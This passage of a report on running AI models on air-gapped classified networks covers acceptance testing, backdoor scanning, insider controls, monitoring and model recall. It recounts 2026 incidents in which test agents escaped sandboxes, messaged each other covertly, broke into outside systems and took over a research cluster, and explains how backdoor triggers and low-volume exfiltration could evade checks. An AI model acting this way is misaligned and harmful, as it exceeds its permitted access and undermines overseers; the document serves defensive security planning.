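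The prompts also have to be independent of each other and similar to those in real use. If testers write 100 questions and reword each one 100 times, they may learn little more than from the original 100, and a failure rate of 3 per cent would remain plausible. Prompts about office work reveal little about how the model will handle intercepted messages.

The result does not apply to a trigger that is absent from the tests. A backdoor that responds only to one phrase produces no failures in prompts without that phrase, whether there are 10,000 of them or 10 billion. An attacker could pick a phrase that appears only in classified work, such as the code name of an operation, which the supplier's testers would have no reason to try. Testers on the closed network have a better chance of finding the phrase because they can use real documents, but they still have to choose a document that contains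 it.

### An invented 30-day schedule

The following schedule is invented. It assumes a trillion-weight model, a cooperative supplier with complete records, and a closed network that already runs an earlier model from the same supplier. The times are rough guesses meant to show which checks would have to share the 30 days.

| Check | Time | Can it happen before public release? | Repeat for each update? |
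|---|---|---|---|
| Verify signatures and hashes | Hours | Yes, once the final file exists | Yes, for every copy |
| Check formats and scan for malware | Hours | Yes | Yes |
| Review new code in the serving stack | 1 week | Yes | Only the parts that changed |
| Repeat the quantization | 1–2 days | Yes | Yes |
| Run and judge behaviour tests on the quantized file | 1 week | Yes | Yes |
| Scan for backdoors | 1 week | Yes | Yes |
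| Have experts try to make the model misbehave | 2 weeks | Partly, on a preview version | Yes, at least in part |
| Audit training data and checkpoints | Months | Yes, by the supplier during training | For each new model |
| Test with real documents, tools and permissions | 1 week | No | Yes |
| Write up the findings and decide | 3 days | No | Yes |

If the supplier hands over the model on the day of its public release, the site can check the files and repeat the conversion on days 1 and 2. The code review, behaviour tests, backdoor scans and expert testing run at the same time, from day 3 to day 16. The courier delivers the model and administrators load it on days 17 and 18. Testers work with real documents until day 25, and an official decides by day 28. An audit of the training data does not fit in the 30 days, so the customer has to rely on the supplier to have done it, or pay someone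 to watch the training as it happens.

The plan has two spare days, which is enough only if nobody finds anything serious. Suppose the experts find a dangerous fault on day 14 and the supplier delivers a corrected model five days later. The corrected file has new weights, a new hash and a new quantized version. Repeating the full 28-day plan would take the site to day 47. Even if the testers cut their two weeks to one, the repeat would finish on day 40. The official would then have to miss the deadline, accept a model with less testing, or install the faulty version with restrictions until the corrected one is ready.

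Starting early helps more than working faster. If government testers could do the two weeks of work during a preview, the site would need about five days after release to check that the final model behaves like the preview. The whole plan would then take 19 days, leaving 11 days to deal with a fault. But this works only if the supplier changes the model little between the preview and the release.

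Repeating the tests for every release and installation is also a problem. If three suppliers release a total of 18 models a year, expert testing takes 36 weeks, which one team could just about manage if the releases were evenly spaced. If each model is then installed on three networks, testing all 54 installations for a week each takes 54 weeks, which is more than one team can do in a year.

### What automation can speed up

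Automation suits much of this work because it is the same each time. Once a site has written its tests, it can run them overnight on every new version, and another AI model can compare the answers with those from the version already in use. If the comparison finds a meaningful difference in 3 per cent of 10,000 answers, a person has 300 to read, which takes five hours instead of 167. Software can also verify every hash and repeat every conversion without skipping steps, as a tired person might. If a busy office keeps cutting short a month of manual testing, a week of automated testing that is always completed may well be safer.

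Backdoor scanning could become part of the same routine. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner to work at scale, and it only has to run the model, not train it. Some runs of the other methods they tried did not finish within 24 hours, even on models of 8 billion weights or fewer. It is still unknown how long any of these methods would take on a model with a trillion weights, or how well they would work.

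Automated tests work least well when testers do not know what to look for. Comparing a new version with the old one cannot reveal a backdoor that both contain. The AI model that judges the answers also makes mistakes. If it misses half of all failures, then after a perfect score on 10,000 prompts the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.06 per cent, rather than 0.03 per cent. The judging model may also share blind spots with the model under test, especially if both come from the same supplier. People should therefore read a random sample of the answers it passes as well as those it flags.

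A fixed set of tests can also leak. A supplier under pressure to deliver could then tune its model to pass, and an attacker could make sure that a backdoor does not activate on those prompts. Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers are ones that depend on the model recognizing its situation rather than on a particular word. A backdoored model that can distinguish an overnight test from a working day could pass all of the site's automated checks. To make the tests more like real work, the site would have to change them often and use its own documents, which takes time from people who know the work.

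## What disconnection stops, and the access controls and monitoring still needed

A backdoor that gets past every test does less harm in a model with no outside connection. An intruder attacking a serving stack from another country needs a way to send instructions in and get data out, and an air gap removes both.

Disconnection does not stop people and objects that are allowed to cross the network's boundary. An administrator can copy a file, a courier can bring in an infected drive, and an engineer can connect the closed network to an open one by choosing a wrong setting. Most of the public evidence concerns infected drives and, since 2026, wrong settings and overlooked connections.

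### Infected drives

In 2008, someone put an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, disclosed the case in *Defending a New Domain* (2010). The malicious code copied itself onto a network run by US Central Command and spread unnoticed across classified and unclassified systems, from which it could have sent data to servers under foreign control. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency and called the incident the most significant breach of US military computers ever. CHDS, a US centre for homeland security studies, reports his explanation that somebody had been using the drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one, as a person does when delivering a model on a drive.

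Some of the people who cleaned up the infection doubted Lynn's account. Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, reports that the code was a variant of a three-year-old worm that the security firm Symantec had rated "very low" risk. Officers told him it was never clear who had sent it or whether any information had got out. The military's secret and top-secret networks had only very thin connections to the internet, so an intruder would have struggled to use the worm there. Lynn replied that the worm was tied to a foreign intelligence service. He agreed it was not a very capable threat but thought this made the breach more worrying.

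Both sides accept that the worm reached classified machines, but there are doubts about who was responsible and what they gained. Although the separation didn't stop the worm from getting in, it may well have prevented most of the data from leaving.

The clean-up took nearly 14 months. The general in charge of US Strategic Command asked how many computers were on the network and still had no answer after more than a month. The Pentagon banned removable drives from November 2008 to February 2010. A similar ban today would stop all hand-carried model deliveries without an exemption, and a site that relied on those deliveries would keep running an old model until the ban ended.

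The security company ESET (2021) later compared the 17 publicly known toolkits that attackers had built to cross air gaps. All carried data on USB drives and were built for espionage, though at least one could also carry out sabotage. About half could only bring data out. The others could also carry commands in, which let an attacker control the infected machine remotely, but only as fast as someone moved the drive.

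Academic researchers have demonstrated many other ways to get data across an air gap, using physical signals that a computer gives off. ESET found no confirmed attack that used one, so it advises defenders to deal with USB drives before spending money on rarer threats. This is sensible for a site with a limited budget. But ESET could count only the tools that had been discovered. Several had been in use for many years before that, partly because isolated machines do not send security companies the automatic reports that usually reveal new malware. A method that left fewer traces than a USB drive would be less likely to appear in the survey.

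All 17 sets of tools attacked Windows. Large AI serving clusters mostly run Linux, so these tools would not have worked on them. However, the desktop computer used to scan incoming drives may well run Windows.

Attackers still use this method. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes tools that use removable drives to pass commands and stolen data between connected and isolated computers. The security company Zscaler discovered the tools in December 2025 and attributes them to a group backed by North Korea. Park shows what the tools can do but does not name an isolated network that they have entered.

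A thief can use a drive to steal a customer's secrets much more easily than a supplier's weights. Suppose malware can hide 16 gigabytes on a drive each time somebody carries the drive out. Stealing a terabyte of weights would take 63 trips, or eight if the thief first compressed the trillion-weight release copy to 125 gigabytes. A single trip could carry about 3 billion words of prompts and answers.

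### Test environments that had a way out

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that AI agents had left environments their staff believed were closed. Both companies were testing how well their models could break into computers, and had turned off some of the usual safeguards for the tests.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers in the cloud. OpenAI had given them no internet access and, in most cases, no means of contacting each other. But the sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software packages, and that service could reach the internet. The agents found flaws in the service and used it to leave messages for one another and get out to the internet. In July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company behind the model hub. They also gained administrator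 access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

The agents first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of it within days. On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out the package service, OpenAI's security team opened an incident, but its leaders did not know how much the agents had been communicating. The team rebuilt the service by 8 July, and the agents regained internet access the same day. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the cause, 54 days after the first access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

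Jason Keirstead, an executive at LangGuard AI quoted in The Stack, called the agents' access to a server that fetches outside files "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI had allowed it so that models could install software. Models on a closed network also need software packages, and somebody has to supply them without opening a similar path to the outside.

OpenAI has since separated its sandboxes more strictly and changed its networks so that one compromised service should not be enough to reach the internet. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools during reinforcement learning or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

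Anthropic's boundary failed in a simpler way. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Anthropic told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner, Irregular. Claude got into the systems of three real organizations, in most cases believing they were part of the exercise. The two organizations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

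Anthropic found these incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure led it to review its own records. In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office noted that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months and doubted that the company's own systems would ever have caught it. Anthropic has promised continuous monitoring of its tests and stricter checks on outside testers. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. According to Nolan (2026), Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks.

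In a follow-up, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not warned of misbehaviour this serious. It has since added tests for such misbehaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. Customers should therefore not assume that a supplier's audits would reveal how an agent behaves when its task is impossible.

### What an air gap would have changed

The machines in all of these environments had a working route to the internet, and the companies relied on software and settings to block it. An air gap would have removed the physical route, so the agents could not have reached Hugging Face or the three organizations in Anthropic's report.

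An air gap would not have prevented the rest of OpenAI's incident. The agents exchanged messages, disabled a shared service and took over a research cluster inside the company's own network. On a classified network, the systems that agents can reach could hold intelligence reports or operate equipment. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues treats a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a kind of insider, but has no measures specific to such models.

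Many classified networks also lack a complete air gap. They have cross-domain gateways, remote users and links between sites, each of which is safe only if configured correctly. Staff can check the configuration from inside the network by trying to reach addresses that should be unreachable, before an agent starts work and after every network change. Once automated, the check takes minutes. Anthropic says that validating every internet path beforehand would have helped reveal its own problem sooner.

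The incidents are weak evidence of how often an ordinary office assistant would misbehave, because the agents had been told to break into something and the OpenAI ones were often working on tasks that no model had ever solved. When OpenAI later tested a model with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, its tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. That result is less reassuring for a customer that takes the weights without the supplier's safety stack than for users of the commercial product, because the customer's setup is more like the one in which the incidents occurred.

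### Late patches and slow recall

Disconnection delays software fixes. Researchers regularly find flaws in the libraries and drivers in a serving stack, and attackers can learn where a flaw was from the published fix. A closed site has to wait for the next delivery and check it before installing a fix that a connected service could install the same day.

If deliveries come every *D* days and checking takes *c* days, a fix takes *D*/2 + *c* days on average and *D* + *c* days at worst. The table assumes that checking takes five days and that researchers publish 24 serious flaws a year in the software the site uses.

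| Deliveries | Average wait for a fix | Longest wait | Known serious flaws open at any time, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 20 days | 35 days | 1.3 |
| Every 7 days | 8.5 days | 12 days | 0.6 |

An air gap reduces the number of people who can exploit an unpatched flaw, but it doesn't fix the flaw. Malware on infected media, a dishonest employee or a misbehaving agent can still exploit it. ESET's Alexis Dorais-Joncas said of isolated networks in general that an air gap does not stop attackers from "preying on outdated systems or poor employee habits". More frequent update deliveries shorten the wait for a fix, but each one requires someone to carry in another drive, which could be infected.

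Safety updates arrive with the same delay. If users of a public chatbot find a way to make it ignore its restrictions, the copy on the closed network keeps the weakness until the next delivery, even if its users have already read about it in the news. A site can shorten the delay by accepting filters separately from weights, because it can test a new filter in a day or two without repeating the tests on the main model.

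Recalling a delivered model is the hardest of these problems. After the July incident, OpenAI was able to quarantine the weights of the research model that had done most of the damage because it controlled the machines that held them. The developer of a delivered model can only warn the customer, who then has to find every copy. If a site keeps the original file and two quantized versions, with one backup of each, it has six files to delete. Three networks set up this way would have 18, plus any versions the customer has trained further and the copies on the drives that brought the model in.

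A supplier could ensure that it can recall a model by issuing keys that expire unless it renews them. But the US Defense Department would see this as the kill switch it accused Anthropic of having. A fairer version might let the customer's own officials hold the renewal key. A forgotten copy would then stop working after a few months, while a model in use would keep running for as long as the officials wanted it.

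### Who may do what

The official advice that best fits a closed site is NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), written with six partners from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for organizations that run someone else's model on their own premises or in a private cloud, especially where the threat is high. It recommends two-person control over access to the weights, encryption keys in a hardware security module, and separate accounts for users and administrators.

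The guidance leaves each organization to decide who does which job. The table gives one possible division for a classified site. The added times are rough guesses for when the people involved are on duty.

| Task | Who carries it out | Who else must agree | Harm it limits | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the key to the weights | A key officer | A second key officer | Theft of the weights | Minutes |
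| Load the weights | A site administrator | A security officer, who compares the hash | Tampering | About half an hour |
| Change the filters | A safety engineer | The head of testing | Misuse, and loss of functions that users need | 1–2 days |
| Train the model further | A model engineer | The owner of the data and a security officer | Leaks between users, and new backdoors | 1–2 weeks, with new tests |
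| Give an agent a tool | The owner of the system that the tool acts on | A security officer | Damage or leaks by the agent | 1–3 days |
| Export logs | A log custodian | A classification reviewer | Leaks of secrets | Several days |

Two-person approval, which the draft SL5 standard also requires, causes delays when someone is away. If each key officer can be reached within an hour 90 per cent of the time, a site with two officers can reach both only 81 per cent of the time. With four officers, it can reach at least two of them 99.6 per cent of the time. But six different pairs could then release the key, instead of one, which gives a foreign intelligence service more people to try to recruit.

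The site can avoid the most dangerous delays by requiring two people only for steps that add risk. One person on duty should be able to stop a model, remove an agent's tool or tighten a filter. Restarting the model, restoring the tool or loosening the filter would need two people. To respond quickly, the site has to accept that mistaken shutdowns will sometimes interrupt important work.

Requiring two approvals achieves little if one person controls everything else. Separation of duties means nobody can both make a change and hide it. For example, an administrator who runs the serving machines should not be able to edit their logs, and an engineer who writes a new filter should not judge its test results. This addresses tampering and insider theft. It adds little daily work once the roles exist, but a site with only five cleared specialists may not have enough people to fill them. It may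 have to share reviewers with another site, which can add days to a decision.

The rules for agents are the least settled. Suppose an agent summarizes maintenance reports and needs to read one database. An administrator could let it read only that database, for 90 days, instead of giving it the same permissions as the mechanic who uses it, who can also order parts and send messages. The OpenAI case, in which a service for installing packages had looked harmless, shows that the reviewer also has to check what the tool itself can reach.

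NSA's 2024 guidance recommends strict access rules for people but doesn't cover which tools an agent may use. The 2026 expert ranking by Gekker and colleagues, which lists areas that still need work, placed a framework for agents' permissions third in importance and protocols for auditing AI systems seventh. A site that installs agents has to write most of its own rules for them, and nobody appears to have published a test of which rules prevent harm without making the agent useless.

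### Monitoring inside the network

After 2008, Lynn argued that some intruders would always get past the boundary, so the military had to look for them inside its own networks. For a model, that search starts with logs. NSA and its partners recommend recording inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, and storing the records where nobody can change them. With agents, a site also needs a record of every action, because an agent may take a harmful action and then give a harmless-sounding answer.

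Logs of prompts and answers are cheap to store. If 10,000 users each make 50 requests a day, and a prompt and its answer together take up 8 kilobytes, the site collects 4 gigabytes a day, or about 1.5 terabytes a year. Logging does not noticeably delay the user. The logs can help with misuse, leaks and malfunctions, but they also collect many secrets, which the site has to guard as carefully as the documents they came from.

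Reading the logs takes far more effort. If a classifier flags one request in 1,000, those users produce 500 flags a day. Reviewing them at three minutes each takes 25 hours of work a day, more than three full-time jobs. Reviewers need clearances and permission to see the users' work, whoever employs them. A reviewer from the user's own unit is easy to authorize but may be reluctant to report a colleague, while a more independent reviewer from another unit may need several days to get permission.

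Reading a small random sample of records is a poor substitute for checking them all. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found only six in which Claude had attacked real systems. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six, and an even chance would have required a sample of about 15,400. A site therefore needs software to check every record, even if people read only what it flags.

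OpenAI gives some evidence that automated checking can work. Its monitors scan a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but they were not running on the tests that led to the July incident. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it had improved the monitors using what it learned from that same incident. The result shows that the warning signs were visible in the reasoning, but it is much weaker evidence that the monitors would catch a different kind of attack. There is no comparable public evidence from a classified network.

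To get this protection, a closed site needs the supplier to deliver the monitor along with the model. The site also needs extra chips to run the monitor and has to update it whenever a new model reasons differently. If the supplier delivers only the main model, the site's staff have to build a monitor themselves or do without one.

An alert also has to reach somebody who can act. OpenAI's 30-minute limit is fast for people, but an agent that takes one action every five seconds takes 360 in that time, and a hundred such agents take 36,000. The company wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown automatically. On a military network, a false alarm could then shut down a system in the middle of an operation. One compromise is for the software to suspend an agent's tools immediately but let the agent keep answering questions, and for the officer on duty to decide whether to shut it down completely.

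Alerts on unusual volume work best against theft of the weights. Suppose 5 gigabytes a day normally leave a site through its gateway, and a 10 per cent rise triggers an alert. A thief who stays just below that level can take half a gigabyte a day, so stealing a terabyte of weights would take more than five years, or about eight months if they were compressed to 125 gigabytes. A cap on outgoing data sets a similar limit without relying on anyone to respond. The theft of a single document would almost never trigger the same alert. A limit on how many documents one account can open in a day is more useful for that, though it will sometimes hold up an analyst with an urgent deadline until someone approves more.

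### Updates in and reports out

A site can rely less on drives by installing a one-way link, often called a data diode. This is typically an optical fibre with a transmitter at the outside end and only a receiver at the inside end, so no signal can travel back. It would have blocked the return path that all the tools in ESET's survey needed for espionage, provided the site also stopped people from taking drives out.

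The receiver cannot request missing data, so the sender usually transmits everything more than once and the receiver checks the hashes. At 10 gigabits per second, sending a terabyte twice takes about 27 minutes. The link protects against remote control and theft, but not against harmful material in the delivery. NSA and its partners advise organizations to inspect an imported model in a separate secure area before running it in their working environment. Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance* summarizes a later information sheet that extends the concern about outside sources to training data, software, hardware and third-party services. Inspecting everything adds days to each delivery, depending on how much of the acceptance testing the site repeats.

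A one-way link into the network cannot carry reports of the model's faults back to the supplier. Sending out the logs would be dangerous even with the obvious secrets removed, since a name or place can often be worked out from the remaining text. A sanitized report leaves out all of the original text. It might give the model's version and hash, the number of requests and refusals, and a description of each fault, such as "the model drops the word 'not' when it translates long sentences".

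A fault report is more useful to the supplier if the supplier can reproduce the fault. Someone at the site can write a new prompt about an invented subject, check that it causes the same error, and send that prompt out in place of the real one. Each prompt may take an hour or two to prepare, and a classification reviewer may then need a few days to approve it. Some faults will appear only with the secret material, and the supplier can't investigate those unless it has cleared staff at the site.

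Even usage totals can reveal sensitive information. If requests about one region triple in a week, anyone who sees the weekly totals could guess that an operation is coming. Monthly totals rounded to the nearest 10,000 would hide most such changes, but they would also hide a sudden rise in refusals that the supplier might have recognized as a fault. People should write the reports, because a compromised model could hide a secret in the wording of a report that looks harmless.

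### Practising a withdrawal

When a supplier warns that a delivered model has a dangerous flaw, the site should already know who decides and what happens next. A workable plan has six steps:

1. The supplier sends a signed warning that identifies the model by its hashes, including those of its quantized versions.
2. A named official decides whether to withdraw the model or restrict it.
3. The officer on duty removes the agents' tools and stops new requests.
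4. Administrators switch users to an earlier model or to another supplier's.
5. Key officers destroy the keys to the faulty weights, and administrators restart the machines to clear the unencrypted copy from memory.
6. A security officer checks the register of copies and accounts for every file, backup and drive.

Destroying the encryption keys is much faster than finding and erasing every copy, but it works only if nobody has made an unencrypted copy or kept a second key, so the last step is still necessary.

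NSA and its partners recommend several parts of such a plan: the ability to return quickly to the last version that worked, cut off all incoming connections in a major incident, and delete models and keys beyond recovery. A site that deletes each old version as soon as a new one arrives has nothing to return to, but keeping one for emergencies means guarding another copy and continuing to test it with current software. The old version may also share the flaw, in which case the site needs a different supplier's model or staff who can still do the work by hand.

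A rehearsal shows how long each step takes and can reveal problems, such as a reserve model that no longer works with the current database or a team that has kept its own backup. A half-day exercise every three months would interrupt normal service for a total of two days a year, unless the site can run it at night on spare machines. The Defense Department needed 220 days to stop using Claude, which suggests that users need a replacement they have already tried, although that figure is not a good guide to an emergency withdrawal.

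There is little public evidence on how well withdrawal works. Nobody appears to have published results from a rehearsal on a classified network or an account of an urgent recall from one. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked playbooks for AI security incidents third for cost-effectiveness among all their proposals, so a customer could reasonably require the supplier to provide a playbook before the first delivery.
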